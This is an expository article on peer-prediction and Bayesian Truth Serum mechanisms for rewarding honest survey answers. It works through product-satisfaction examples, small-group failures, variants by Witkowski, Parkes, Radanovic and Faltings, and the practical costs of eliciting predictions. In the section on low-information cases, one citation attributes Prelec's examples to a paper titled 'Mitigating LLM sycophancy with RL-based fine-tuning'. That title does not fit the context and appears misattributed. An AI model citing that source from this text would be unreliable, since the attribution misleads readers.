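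One more step is necessary, because the peers of a lone liar don't know about the lie. They still predict honest answers, so the liar's expected score is no longer equal to the mutual information. Bayes' rule shows what happens to it. If a respondent answers a and the peer's signal is b, the logarithm that determines the information score can be rewritten as

ln( f(a) / P(a | b) ) = ln( P(F | a, b) / P(F | b) ).

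On the right-hand side, P(F | a, b) is the probability that someone would give to the true frequencies if they knew the peer's signal and believed the respondent's answer. The denominator does not depend on the answer, so choosing an answer is like submitting a forecast of the true frequencies and being scored by the logarithmic rule. On average, a forecast made by taking a lie at face value scores no better than one made by allowing for the liar's strategy, whose average score is exactly the mutual information of the garbled answer. The liar's average score is therefore at most this mutual information, which is at most that of the honest answer.

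The user who lies about half of the bad experiences shows both steps. This user's expected score is 0.021, below the 0.032 of the garbled answer, and both are below 0.078. A user who always reverses the truth loses no information, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. But the peers don't know about it, so the expected score is −0.36. Faltings gives a shorter proof that treats the score and the mutual information as equal even for a lone liar. The mutual information is only an upper limit on the score in this case, but the conclusion is the same.

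The rewritten formula also gives the exact amount by which lying lowers a user's expected score. A dissatisfied user and a satisfied peer have one signal of each kind, which together imply a 0.60 probability that the product is good. If the user claims to be satisfied, the implied probability rises to 0.95. If the peer is dissatisfied, the same lie raises it from 0.10 to 0.60. The Kullback–Leibler divergences between the honest and false probabilities are 0.578 with a satisfied peer and 0.551 with a dissatisfied one. Weighted by the user's chances of meeting each kind of peer, they average 0.567, which is the difference between the expected scores of 0.277 for honesty and −0.290 for lying.

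As in the peer-prediction method, an answer stands for a forecast, but here the forecast is of how often each answer occurs in the whole population. The centre can score this forecast without knowing the prior, because it needs only the ratio of actual to predicted shares.

Lying lowers a respondent's score only slightly when signals hardly change anyone's beliefs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* reports two such cases from Prelec's paper. In one, the public already has good information about the frequencies. If users of the product started out 99% sure that it was good, instead of 80%, lying would lower a dissatisfied user's score by only 0.09. In the other, people give the same answer for different reasons, so sharing an answer is weaker evidence that they share a view of the world.

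Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information mainly to compare equilibria. If everyone follows the same dishonest strategy and correctly predicts the resulting answers, the average information score equals the mutual information of the garbled answers. No equilibrium can therefore have a higher average information score than the truthful one. If all users say "satisfied" and predict that everyone will, they score zero. The peer-prediction method lacks this advantage because its forecasts come from a fixed prior and do not adjust to what people do. Under the quadratic table, users who all said "satisfied" would earn 0.955 each, while honest users would average 0.70.

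### Why the scores sum to zero

If the two scores have equal weight, the payments to all respondents sum to zero. A share f(k) of the respondents gives each answer k, so the average information score is

Σ f(k) × ln( f(k) / g(k) ).

To find the average prediction score, the centre averages ln p(k) over all respondents, which by definition gives ln g(k). The result is

Σ f(k) × ln( g(k) / f(k) ),

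the same quantity with the opposite sign. For the good product, the average information score is 0.032 and the average prediction score is −0.032. For the bad product, the figures are 0.261 and −0.261.

The zero-sum result follows from algebra alone and does not depend on honesty, a common prior or a large group. It requires the geometric mean of the predictions, since the terms would not cancel with an ordinary average. It also requires each respondent's own reports to count towards f and g. Faltings uses a version that leaves them out, so in a finite group its payments sum only approximately to zero.

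A centre can therefore run the Bayesian Truth Serum without a budget, with some respondents paying others. But with equal weights, a satisfied user of the product expects a total of −0.03 and would refuse to take part if free to do so. A dissatisfied user expects 0.14. The centre can solve this by also paying each respondent a flat fee, but then it needs a budget.

Another drawback of equal weights is that the total is always zero, so the group as a whole earns no more from honesty than from any other behaviour. Faltings sees the competition between respondents as a protection against collusion. Kong and Schoenebeck instead give the information score more weight than the prediction score, which is the same as choosing an α below one. The average payment in any equilibrium is then proportional to the average information score, and respondents earn at least as much on average in the truthful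 equilibrium as in any other. If the information score counts double, honest users of the product earn 0.078 on average, while users who all say "satisfied" still earn nothing.

### What the total score measures

With equal weights, the total score also has a simple meaning. Cvitanic (2023), in *Truth-Incentive Surveys*, derives it from Bayes' rule. In the truthful equilibrium, a respondent's total score equals

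ln P(F | own signal) − the average of ln P(F | signal) over all respondents.

The first term is the logarithm of the probability of the true frequencies given the respondent's signal. The second term is the same for everyone, so the respondents whose signals made them most confident in the true frequencies score highest.

The table shows this. If the product is good, satisfied users gave the truth a probability of 0.90 and dissatisfied users gave it 0.40. The satisfied users' total is higher by 0.081 + 0.730 = 0.811, which is ln(0.90 / 0.40). If the product is bad, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, and the dissatisfied users' total is higher by ln 6, or 1.79.

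The centre can rank users by how well they judged the situation, even though it never asked anyone how likely the product was to be good and does not know which frequencies go with a good product. Prelec describes this as a way of finding experts when nobody can check the answers, and later methods that look for the "surprisingly popular" answer build on it. The ranking can identify people who know the right answer to a factual question only if the frequencies contain enough information to settle it.

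In an equivalent formula that Prelec also gives, each respondent's total is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its share under the prior. Before anyone tried the product, users expected 80% satisfaction and 20% dissatisfaction. For the good product, the ratios are 0.90 / 0.80 and 0.10 / 0.20, and the difference between their logarithms is again 0.811. The predictions therefore let the centre compare the answers with the prior without knowing it.

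### Does the formula need a logarithm?

Many scoring rules make honest forecasts the best choice, so it isn't obvious why the Bayesian Truth Serum should use the logarithmic one. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that if another function from a broad class of convex functions replaces the logarithm in the information score, the average information score is still highest when everyone is honest. But the change may give an individual respondent a reason to lie.

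In the example of the product with delighted, satisfied and disappointed users, suppose the centre pays the plain ratio of an answer's actual share to a peer's prediction, without the logarithm. This rule belongs to the class that Kong and Schoenebeck studied. If the others are honest, a satisfied user expects to earn 1.06 by answering honestly and 1.25 by claiming to be delighted. When the product is bad, the false claim pays zero, whereas with the logarithm the loss would be unlimited.

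For ordinary forecasts, there is an old argument that singles out the logarithm. Call a payment local if it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The quadratic rule is not local, because it also uses the probabilities of events that did not happen. Suppose that a local rule pays F(p) when the forecaster gave probability p to the actual outcome. A forecaster with beliefs q chooses p to maximize Σ q(x)F(p(x)), while keeping the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, q(x)F′(p(x)) must be the same constant λ for every outcome x. If honesty is the best choice, then p = q, so p × F′(p) = λ and

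F(p) = λ ln p + a constant.

The logarithmic rule is therefore the only smooth, local and strictly proper rule for three or more outcomes, apart from rescaling. The argument fails for two outcomes because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which makes every rule local.

Cvitanić and colleagues extended this argument to surveys whose outcomes nobody can check. Their version of locality requires payments in the truthful equilibrium to depend on the probabilities respondents gave to the actual state of the world, not on how they divided the rest among other states. They proved that every truthful mechanism with this property ranks respondents by the probability they gave to the actual state, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does.

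The proof that the payments must be logarithmic requires some smoothness and a further condition called separation of variables. This condition concerns the gap between the scores of two groups of respondents with different signals. As the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual state vary together, the change in this gap must not depend on what a third group believed. The condition is hard to justify intuitively, but the result is false without it. Cvitanic gives an example with three groups in which the payment is a logarithm plus a polynomial in all three groups' probabilities. Even in such cases, the gap between the scores of two groups with similar beliefs is approximately proportional to the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

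Under these theorems, a centre that wants to rank respondents by expertise as well as encourage honesty has little choice but to use the logarithm. A centre that wants only honesty has other options, such as choice-matching, which Cvitanic describes in the same presentation. Choice-matching pays respondents for the accuracy of their own predictions and for the average accuracy of the people who gave the same answer, and it can use any strictly proper scoring rule. With the quadratic rule, a dissatisfied user of the product expects other dissatisfied users to score 0.52 and satisfied users to score 0.395, the same figures as under the peer-prediction method, and so prefers to report being dissatisfied.

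*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), also by Kong and Schoenebeck, presents another mechanism. It pairs respondents at random and lowers their scores if they give the same answer but make different predictions. A respondent who gives a false answer can then expect a penalty, because their honest prediction will differ from those of people who gave that answer truthfully. Honesty is again a strict equilibrium with any strictly proper scoring rule, if respondents are exchangeable and different signals lead to different predictions.

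## Can predictions work with few respondents or differing beliefs?

Prelec's theorem assumes an infinite group whose members share a prior. But a paper may have only three reviewers, and a loyal customer may expect more from a product than a newcomer does. Cvitanić and colleagues expect their results on the logarithm to hold approximately in large finite samples, but they call the exact theory for finite groups "very different" and leave it to future work.

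### Why the original scores fail in small groups

Small groups can easily have an answer that nobody gives, and the logarithm of its share is then minus infinity. Prelec's formula for finite groups avoids this by adding one imaginary answer of each kind to the count. To score a respondent, it also leaves out the reports of that respondent and one other person, repeats this for each other person, and adds up the results. With three respondents and two possible answers, each share comes from one real answer and two imaginary ones, so it can only be 1/3 or 2/3.

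These shares are too close to one half for a fair comparison with the predictions. In the product example, if the one remaining user is satisfied, the share of "dissatisfied" is 1/3 and the prediction for it is 0.15. If that user is dissatisfied, the share is 2/3 and the prediction is 0.40. Either way, "dissatisfied" looks more common than predicted and "satisfied" less common, so a satisfied user expects an information score of −0.59 for telling the truth and 1.51 for lying.

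Witkowski and Parkes published a counterexample with three respondents, who each observe a high or a low signal. With probability 0.7 the world is in a state where 80% of signals are high, and otherwise it is in a state where 10% are. A respondent with a high signal gives a probability of 0.764 that another respondent's signal is high, and a respondent with a low signal gives 0.339. If the other two are honest, a respondent with a high signal expects a total score of −0.450 for an honest answer and +0.298 for a false one.

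In a very large group, the same respondent has a higher expected score when telling the truth. Witkowski and Parkes give expected scores of 0.191 for honesty and −0.243 for lying, but they treat the share of high signals as certain to equal its expected value. Using the two possible shares, 80% and 10%, gives 0.13 and −0.33, so honesty still scores higher.

The imaginary answers matter less as the group grows. In the product example, answering honestly is the best choice for both kinds of user once there are thirteen users, provided the others answer and predict honestly. This threshold depends on the prior.

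### Shifting another respondent's prediction

Witkowski and Parkes's solution is the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, the rule mentioned earlier for two-answer questions and as few as three respondents. To score a user, the centre picks two other users, a reference and a peer, and takes these steps:

1. It takes the reference's prediction y, the stated probability that another user is satisfied.
2. It computes a shift δ, the distance from y to the nearer end of the scale: δ = min(y, 1 − y).
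3. It raises the prediction to y + δ if the user answered "satisfied" and lowers it to y − δ if the user answered "dissatisfied".
4. It scores the shifted value against the peer's answer with the quadratic rule. This is the user's information score.
5. It scores the user's own prediction against the peer's answer with the same rule and adds the result.

The quadratic rule here pays between 0 and 1. A respondent who forecasts v receives 2v − v² if the peer is satisfied and 1 − v² if not. If the true probability is p, forecasting v lowers the expected payment by (p − v)² compared with forecasting p.

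In the product example, an honest reference predicts either 0.85 or 0.60, which gives the following information scores.

| Reference's prediction | User's answer | Shifted value | Score if the peer answers "satisfied" | Score if the peer answers "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | "satisfied" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | "dissatisfied" | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | "satisfied" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
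| 0.60 | "dissatisfied" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Suppose the reference is satisfied. A satisfied user who knew this would have two good experiences to learn from and would put the probability of a satisfied peer at 0.876. That is closer to 1.00 than to 0.70, so the honest answer gives the better forecast. A dissatisfied user who knew this would have one good and one bad experience to learn from and would put the probability at exactly 0.70, which is what the honest answer produces.

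If the reference is dissatisfied, the probabilities are 0.70 for a satisfied user and 0.45 for a dissatisfied one. The first is closer to 1.00 and the second to 0.20, so both users again do better by answering honestly.

Users don't know the reference's experience, but they don't need to, because the honest answer scores higher in either case. A satisfied user expects an average information score of 0.85 for telling the truth and 0.81 for lying. A dissatisfied user expects 0.75 for telling the truth and 0.60 for lying.

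The general proof has two parts. The first shows that the user's own experience always moves the probability to the correct side of the reference's prediction y, which is above y after a good experience and below y after a bad one. A good experience makes every quality level with an above-average satisfaction rate more likely and every level with a below-average rate less likely, so it raises the expected satisfaction rate. A bad experience lowers it. An honest reference's prediction already takes one experience into account, so the user's own experience is a second one that moves the probability up or down from y.

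The second part is that the two shifted values are equally far from y. A probability above y is therefore closer to y + δ, and one below y is closer to y − δ. Subtracting the two squared distances shows that answering "satisfied" instead of "dissatisfied" changes the expected score by

(p − y + δ)² − (p − y − δ)² = 4δ(p − y),

which is positive exactly when p is above y. Apart from the factor 4δ, this is the simple three-user rule described earlier, in which a user who says "satisfied" bets on satisfaction at a price set by someone else's prediction.

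The formula also shows that any positive δ preserves the incentive to be honest, and a larger δ strengthens it. An earlier technical report by Witkowski and Parkes used half the shift. In their counterexample, a respondent with a high signal expects an information score of 0.811 for telling the truth and 0.748 for lying with half the shift. With the full shift, the scores are 0.79 and 0.664, which doubles the advantage of honesty.

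The argument relies on the quadratic rule, because under the logarithmic rule the nearer of two forecasts is not always the better one. In the product example, "satisfied" always produces a shifted value of 1.00, and the logarithmic rule would give that value an infinite penalty whenever the peer was dissatisfied.

Each respondent's total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money and the centre can scale the payments to fit a budget. Predictions of 0% or 100% no longer cause infinite scores, though they make the shift zero and so remove the incentive to answer honestly. The centre can also score respondents in groups of three and publish each group's answers before the next group arrives.

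### More than two answers

Shifting a prediction up or down makes sense only when there are two possible answers. For longer lists, Radanovic and Faltings pay a respondent for giving the same answer as another respondent, called the reference. The payment is 1/y, where y is the probability that the reference predicted for that answer. If the two answers differ, the respondent receives nothing for the answer. A proper scoring rule again determines the payment for the respondent's own prediction. The method works with as few as two respondents.

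In the product example, a match on "satisfied" earns 1/0.85 = 1.18 and a match on "dissatisfied" earns 1/0.40 = 2.50. A dissatisfied user expects 0.40 × 2.50 = 1.00 from answering truthfully and 0.60 × 1.18 = 0.71 from lying. A satisfied user expects 1.00 from answering truthfully and 0.375 from lying.

The honest answer has an expected payment of 1 whatever the prior is. If the reference is honest, a match on answer x can occur only when the reference holds x. The reference's prediction for x is then P(x | x), the probability that someone who holds x gives to another person holding it. A user with signal s who reports x therefore expects

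P(x | s) / P(x | x).

This ratio is 1 when x is the user's true signal. Under the self-predicting condition, people who hold x give it a higher probability than people with any other signal do, so the ratio is below 1 for every false answer. In Witkowski and Parkes's setting, the condition always holds when there are two possible answers, but it must be assumed when there are more.

In an example by Radanovic and Faltings, a respondent who holds the first of three answers gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. People who hold the second answer give it a probability of 0.6, and people who hold the third give it 0.5. Under output agreement, the respondent would report the second answer, since it is the most likely. Dividing each of the respondent's probabilities by the one given by people who hold that answer makes the expected payments 1, 0.67 and 0.6, so the respondent earns the most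 by honestly reporting the first answer.

The condition fails in the earlier example of a product with delighted, satisfied and disappointed users. Nobody is delighted if the product is bad, so a delighted user knows it is good and expects 50% of the others to be satisfied. Satisfied users are less sure that it is good and predict that 42.5% of the others will be satisfied. A delighted user therefore expects to score 0.50/0.425 = 1.18 by claiming to be satisfied, but 1 by telling the truth.

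Payments can also become very large, because matching the reference on an answer they considered 1% likely pays 100. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, suggests multiplying the payment by the smallest probability in the reference's prediction. This keeps payments small but can remove the incentive to answer truthfully. In the product example, the multiplier is 0.15 if the reference is satisfied and 0.40 if not, so a satisfied user expects 0.15 from either answer.

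Witkowski later also extended the shifting method to longer lists. According to Radanovic and Faltings (2014), in *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, his version requires a respondent's signal to raise the probability of the same answer by the largest absolute amount, rather than the largest relative amount.

Rules that score the answer and the prediction separately need some such condition. Radanovic shows that with three or more answers, it is not enough for each answer to seem more common to those who hold it, as each experience does in the example with delighted users.

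### Comparing a respondent's two reports

Radanovic and Faltings avoid this limit by making the score for an answer depend on the respondent's own prediction. Their Divergence-based Bayesian Truth Serum deducts one point from a respondent who gives the same answer as a randomly chosen peer but makes a different prediction. It also scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. Kong and Schoenebeck's similar mechanism builds on it.

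If respondents share a common prior, an honest respondent never loses the point when the others are honest. The method needs only two respondents and doesn't require the self-predicting condition. It works in the example above because a delighted user who claims to be satisfied but predicts honestly has a 50% chance of being paired with a satisfied user whose prediction differs, and so of losing the point.

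In the original product example, a satisfied user who says "dissatisfied" but honestly predicts 0.85 meets a dissatisfied peer with probability 0.15, so the expected penalty is 0.15. The user could avoid the penalty by also lying about the prediction and reporting 0.60, but this lowers the expected prediction score by 0.125 under the unscaled quadratic rule of the peer-prediction table. Either way, lying lowers the user's expected score from the mechanism.

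The centre can set a threshold and penalise only differences above it. Without a threshold, two honest users would lose a point if one rounded 0.85 to 0.8 and the other rounded it to 0.9. The centre measures the difference using the divergence associated with the scoring rule, which for the quadratic rule is the squared distance.

If the centre doesn't know what threshold to use, it can add a third respondent. It then deducts the point only if the user gives the same answer as the peer, the third respondent gives a different answer, and the user's prediction is closer to the third respondent's than to the peer's.

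Exact matches almost never occur between measurements on a continuous scale. Radanovic and Faltings therefore draw a random interval width for each respondent and treat the peer's reading as a match if it falls within an interval of that width centred on the respondent's reading. The permitted difference between predictions grows with the width.

### Respondents without a common prior

The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum can fail when respondents start with different beliefs. Suppose one user was initially 80% sure that the product was good, but everyone else was 95% sure. The others put the probability that a peer is satisfied at 0.89 after a good experience and 0.78 after a bad one. If the first user is satisfied, that user puts the probability at 0.876 if the reference respondent is also satisfied and 0.70 if not. Both figures are below the reference respondent's corresponding prediction,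 so a user who knows that the others are more optimistic does better to report dissatisfaction.

The divergence-based method allows respondents' initial beliefs to differ somewhat. It works if the predictions of any two people with the same signal differ by less than the threshold, and those of any two people with different signals differ by more. For example, suppose some users start out 80% sure that the product is good and others 85% sure. The first group predicts 0.85 after a good experience and 0.60 after a bad one, while the second predicts 0.86 and 0.64. Predictions from users with the same experience differ by at most 0.04, and predictions from users with different experiences differ by at least 0.21, so the centre can easily choose a threshold between them.

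If the second group starts out 95% sure, no threshold works. Dissatisfied users predict 0.60 in the first group and 0.78 in the second, while a satisfied user in the first group predicts 0.85. The 0.78 prediction is closer to the satisfied user's prediction than to the other dissatisfied user's.

For measurements with normal priors, even small differences in beliefs rule out a general guarantee of truthfulness. In the earlier example of noisy readings, a respondent whose prior has mean 0 and who gets a reading of 4 expects other readings to average 3. So does a second respondent whose prior has mean 3 and the same variance, and who gets a reading of 3. The two have the same beliefs about other people's reports and make the same prediction, so no payment based on an answer and a prediction can give the first a reason to report 4 and the second a reason to report 3. Radanovic and Faltings use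 this argument to prove that no such mechanism is truthful for all normal priors when priors may differ between respondents.

Witkowski and Parkes get the additional information they need by asking each user for a prediction both before and after the experience. In the product example, every user first predicts 0.80. A good experience raises the prediction to 0.85, and a bad one lowers it to 0.60. The centre can infer the user's experience from the direction of the change without asking for an answer, but each user has to make two predictions instead of one.

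A single prediction after the experience would not be enough, because a dissatisfied user of this product and a satisfied user of the rival product described earlier both predict 0.60. The dissatisfied user's prediction fell from 0.80, while the satisfied user's rose from 0.47.

The centre uses a proper scoring rule to score both of a user's predictions against another user's experience, which it infers from that other user's two predictions. If the other user is honest, the inference is correct, because a good experience always raises the prediction and a bad one always lowers it. What the centre infers about the first user affects only other people's payments, so the first user does best by predicting honestly both times. The method works with only two users, who can have completely different priors and don't need to know anything about each other's.

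However, the incentive can be weak. A satisfied user can appear dissatisfied by giving a second prediction slightly below 0.80 instead of 0.85. Under the quadratic rule, scaled from 0 to 1, this costs the user about 0.05² = 0.0025, compared with 0.0375 for the same lie under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. The centre would have to pay much more to discourage users who have other reasons to damage the product's reputation.

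The method also requires the centre to reach respondents before they have their private information. A travel site can ask for a prediction at booking and again after the stay, and a conference can ask reviewers after they read the abstract and again after they read the paper. An opinion pollster cannot do this, because people already hold their opinions when the poll begins. A satisfied user who gave both predictions after the experience would earn the most by stating 0.85 twice, so the centre would observe no change.

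Witkowski and Parkes also give a version that replaces the second prediction with an answer. The centre shifts the user's own earlier prediction y towards 1 if the user says "satisfied" and towards 0 if the user says "dissatisfied", and scores the result with the quadratic rule. In the simplest form, the shifted value is

(1 − 2δ)y + 2δx,

where x is 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "dissatisfied". With δ = 0.10, an initial prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.84 or 0.64, which is close to the true values of 0.85 and 0.60.

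Here a shift that is too large can make lying the better choice. With δ = 0.40, the shifted values are 0.96 and 0.16. A dissatisfied user's true probability of 0.60 is closer to 0.96, so this user does better by saying "satisfied". Honesty is guaranteed if δ is no greater than the gap between the predictions that follow a good and a bad experience, which is 0.25 in the example. (The value 0.5 is excluded because the earlier prediction would then have no effect on the payment.) The centre therefore needs one fewer prediction, but it has to know a minimum for how much an experience changes each user's beliefs. Both versions work only for questions with two answers.

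## What does asking for predictions cost?

In the product example, a prediction is a single number, such as 0.85, because the chance that a peer is dissatisfied is one minus the chance that the peer is satisfied. For a question with m possible answers, each respondent has to state m − 1 probabilities, since all m sum to one, so more detailed questions require more work from respondents.

| Question | Possible answers | Numbers in a full prediction |
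|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or dissatisfied | 2 | 1 |
| One rating on a 7-point scale | 7 | 6 |
| Seven such ratings, predicted separately | 7 each | 42 |
| A ranking of four options | 24 | 23 |
| A ranking of five options | 120 | 119 |
| Ten yes/no measurements, reported together as one answer | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| A quantity on a continuous scale | infinitely many | a whole probability density |

The seven ratings come from a survey in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, in which Schoenegger and Verheyen asked people how far they agreed with seven philosophical statements and what percentage of participants would choose each rating. If the survey had treated the seven ratings as one combined answer, a full prediction would have needed 823,542 numbers. Separate predictions need far fewer numbers, only ten for the ten measurements, but they don't show how the answers go together,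 such as which measurements tend to agree.

Even under strong assumptions, respondents have to report many numbers to predict continuous quantities. If three related quantities are normally distributed, a prediction consists of three means, three variances and three covariances. Kong and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask for covariances, because many people have no intuition for them. The centre could instead divide the scale into cells and ask for the probability of each, but small cells make the prediction very long and large ones discard much of the information. The centre also needs to know something about the prior to choose a sensible cell size. If respondents expect all the temperatures to be within a tenth of a degree of each other, cells one degree wide reveal almost nothing.

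For small groups, Kong and colleagues avoid the problem by asking each respondent for their own reading and the one they expect from someone else. In the earlier example of noisy readings, these would be 4 and 3. Two numbers are enough because the method assumes normal distributions.

Free text has no fixed list of answers whose frequencies respondents could predict. A hotel could sort its guests' reviews into categories and ask guests to predict how common each category is, but the payments wouldn't reflect any detail that the categories miss.

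### Time and difficulty

The number of probabilities people must give does not show how hard they find the task, but two experiments on rankings measured this more directly. The first, reported in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021), recruited 720 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Some named only the top option and others ranked all four. Some also predicted the most common top choice, some predicted a ranking, and the rest made no prediction.

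For both kinds of answer, workers took longer per question on average as the prediction became more complex. They also spent longer on the tutorial, which they had to pass before they could start, but they rated all six formats as about equally difficult. Hosseini and colleagues used the predictions to look for answers that were more common than expected, and this method made fewer errors when the predictions were more detailed. Asking for a top choice and a predicted ranking worked better than asking for a ranking and a predicted top choice, although the two formats took similar amounts of time.

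The second experiment, reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024), extended the method to lists of 36 options. Its 432 participants saw five options at a time and used nine formats. Only one format took significantly longer per question than the others. It asked participants to choose their top three options and then rank all five by how often others would choose them. A simpler format, in which participants chose two options and predicted the two that others would choose, recovered the true order about as well as full rankings did.

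Shorter lists also reduce the number of respondents the method needs. Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the number of respondents to grow at least in proportion to the number of possible rankings, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. If the goal is only to find the best two of five options, there are ten possible pairs.

These results are encouraging for a centre that wants to find correct answers, but less so for one that wants to pay for honest answers. Participants in both experiments received a fixed fee and a bonus for passing an attention check, so their predictions did not affect their pay. They also gave choices and rankings, which the researchers had to convert into probabilities. In 2021, the researchers used two conversion factors per format, chosen by testing values on 15 questions with known answers. A centre without an answer key could not do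 the same, although the 2024 experiment suggests that the exact values matter little for finding the right order.

Numerical predictions matter much more for payments. In the product example, satisfied and dissatisfied users would both predict that "satisfied" is the most common answer. A predicted ranking would therefore hide the difference between 0.85 and 0.60, which the centre needs to set its threshold.

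Some experiments did ask for probabilities, but they do not show how long giving them takes. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, and how many others would claim to recognise each one. Participants paid by the Bayesian Truth Serum took 7 minutes and 23 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes and 28 seconds for the rest. Both groups made predictions, so predicting cannot explain the difference. Weaver and Prelec think the participants paid by the Bayesian Truth Serum were more careful.

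Schoenegger and Verheyen also had every group make predictions, to equalise time and hourly pay. They evidently expected predicting to take a noticeable amount of time, but their design cannot measure how much. None of these four experiments compares people who only answer with people who also state probabilities.

Evidence on dropout is also indirect. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues that compared ways of asking for probabilities. Lists of yes/no choices took respondents twice as long as other formats, such as text boxes, and more people dropped out when given the lists. This suggests that the form of the question affects response time and dropout, as well as the number of probabilities. The study does not show how many people would leave a survey because they had to predict other people's answers.

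### Rounded predictions

Surveyors can make predicting easier by simplifying the questions. Weaver and Prelec asked participants whether they recognised each item, instead of using the usual seven-point scale of familiarity. This reduced each prediction from six numbers to one, but the survey could no longer distinguish vague familiarity from good knowledge. Participants also chose their predictions in steps of ten, from 0% to 100%.

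Rounding predictions can distort the payments because the logarithm makes them sensitive to changes in small probabilities. In the product example, a satisfied user who can only choose multiples of ten has to replace 85% with 80% or 90%. Rounding up raises the prediction for "satisfied" by about a seventeenth but lowers the prediction for "dissatisfied" by a third, from 15% to 10%. If all satisfied users round up, the average prediction for "dissatisfied" falls and that answer's information score rises, from −0.50 to −0.14 for a good product.

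In a very large group, a satisfied user then expects an information score of −0.020 for telling the truth and −0.029 for lying. With exact predictions, the scores were 0.028 and −0.373, so rounding has reduced the advantage of honesty from 0.40 to less than 0.01. If half of the satisfied users round up and half round down, the advantage is still 0.35. The incentive therefore largely remains if rounding errors roughly cancel out, but it can almost disappear if people tend to round in the same direction.

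### Zeros and floors

A prediction of zero causes more trouble than a rounded one. It makes the information score for that answer infinite, and if anybody chooses the answer, the respondent who predicted zero gets a prediction score of minus infinity. The centre can prevent both by requiring every prediction to be at least some minimum, such as 1%.

Suppose a user is certain that everyone will be satisfied, but the product turns out to be bad. With a floor of 1%, the user has to predict 99% satisfied and 1% dissatisfied, and the prediction score is −2.09 instead of minus infinity. With a floor of 0.1%, it is −3.47. A floor also limits how much one extreme prediction can change other people's payments. In a group of 100, a user who predicts 1% dissatisfaction instead of 15% raises the information score for "dissatisfied" by 0.027. Without a floor, a prediction of one in a billion would raise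 it by 0.19.

Setting a minimum for each predicted percentage prevents some honest predictions. Schoenegger and Verheyen required participants to predict at least 1% for each of the seven ratings, so participants could predict at most 94% for any one rating, even if they expected everyone to choose it.

### Small samples and volatile payments

The centre also needs many respondents to measure a small share. Lehmann gives an example in which a reviewer predicts that one in 16 reviewers will recommend a paper. The centre needs at least 16 reviews before this share can occur.

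In practice, the Bayesian Truth Serum needs many more respondents. Suppose 20 people try a good product and each has a 10% chance of being dissatisfied. There is a 27% chance that exactly one is dissatisfied, which gives "dissatisfied" an information score of −1.15, and a 9% chance that exactly four are, which gives it a score of +0.09. An honest user's payment therefore depends heavily on luck.

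Payments become steadier when a survey has many questions. In a second experiment, Weaver and Prelec used 60 items and updated the scores as participants completed the survey. For each item, they took the difference between the scores for claiming and denying recognition, then averaged these differences separately for real and invented items. Both averages changed little as the sample grew from 10 to 36 people. Scores for single items may have varied much more.

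Witkowski and Parkes's counterexample with three respondents shows that honesty is not always best on average in very small groups, contrary to what Weaver and Prelec write. Asking more questions reduces the role of luck but does not correct the bias that small groups can introduce.

Lehmann describes a study of energy price forecasts. Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have received high positive scores, but those who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have received negative scores. Lehmann thinks that this makes no sense and concludes that the experts violated the method's assumptions. They may have, but the formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels, so neighbouring ranges need not have similar scores. A few unexpected answers in a small panel could produce the same pattern.

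To limit costs and keep them predictable, surveyors often pay a fixed bonus to the top-scoring third of participants. Weaver and Prelec paid $25 in their first experiment, and Schoenegger and Verheyen paid £1. Lehmann objects that this distorts the incentives. Under the theorem, honesty maximizes a respondent's average score, but the bonus depends on ranking in the top third. Someone unlikely to rank that high may do better with a risky report that lowers their average score but raises their chance of an exceptional one.

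### Explaining the payments

Even if the payments work as intended, respondents will find it hard to see why. A dissatisfied user would have to estimate how many others are dissatisfied, work out what satisfied and dissatisfied users will predict, and compare the two. The user would also have to accept that an honest answer earns more only on average.

Asking for predictions also makes the payment rule harder to learn from experience. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed participants their payments without explaining them, to see whether people would learn that honest answers earned more. They didn't ask for predictions, because participants would have assumed that the predictions determined the payments, and they judged that this would have made the real rule unrealistically difficult to find.

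Most surveys therefore ask respondents to trust the people running them. Weaver and Prelec told participants that a professor at MIT had invented "Truth Scoring", that the journal *Science* had published it, and that "people who tell the truth score higher overall". Schoenegger and Verheyen used a similar text, and neither text explained the scoring formula.

Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and objects that the promise may be false. Honesty maximizes a respondent's expected payment only if the others are honest and all of the theorem's assumptions hold, and the centre cannot know in advance whether these conditions are met. Suppose that half of the other dissatisfied users claim to be satisfied out of politeness, and that nobody allows for this when making predictions. In a very large group, a dissatisfied user who trusts the promise and tells the truth then expects an information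 score of −0.42, compared with 0.07 for lying.

Some researchers have told respondents that the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards truthful answers while expecting others to lie. Lehmann's example is a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), who told this to one group of the psychologists they surveyed about questionable research practices. They also asked how many of the psychologists who had engaged in each practice would admit it, which presupposes that some would not.

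Lehmann also doubts that such surveys test the payment rule at all. If people believe the promise, they will behave the same way whether or not the centre calculates any scores. The method then resembles the "bogus pipeline", in which psychologists connect people to a machine and falsely tell them it detects lies. Lehmann worries that respondents who discover that the promise is not quite true will stop trusting researchers' instructions. Weaver and Prelec reject the bogus pipeline as unethical because it deceives people. Their own scores were real, and in most of their experiments they paid participants according to them.

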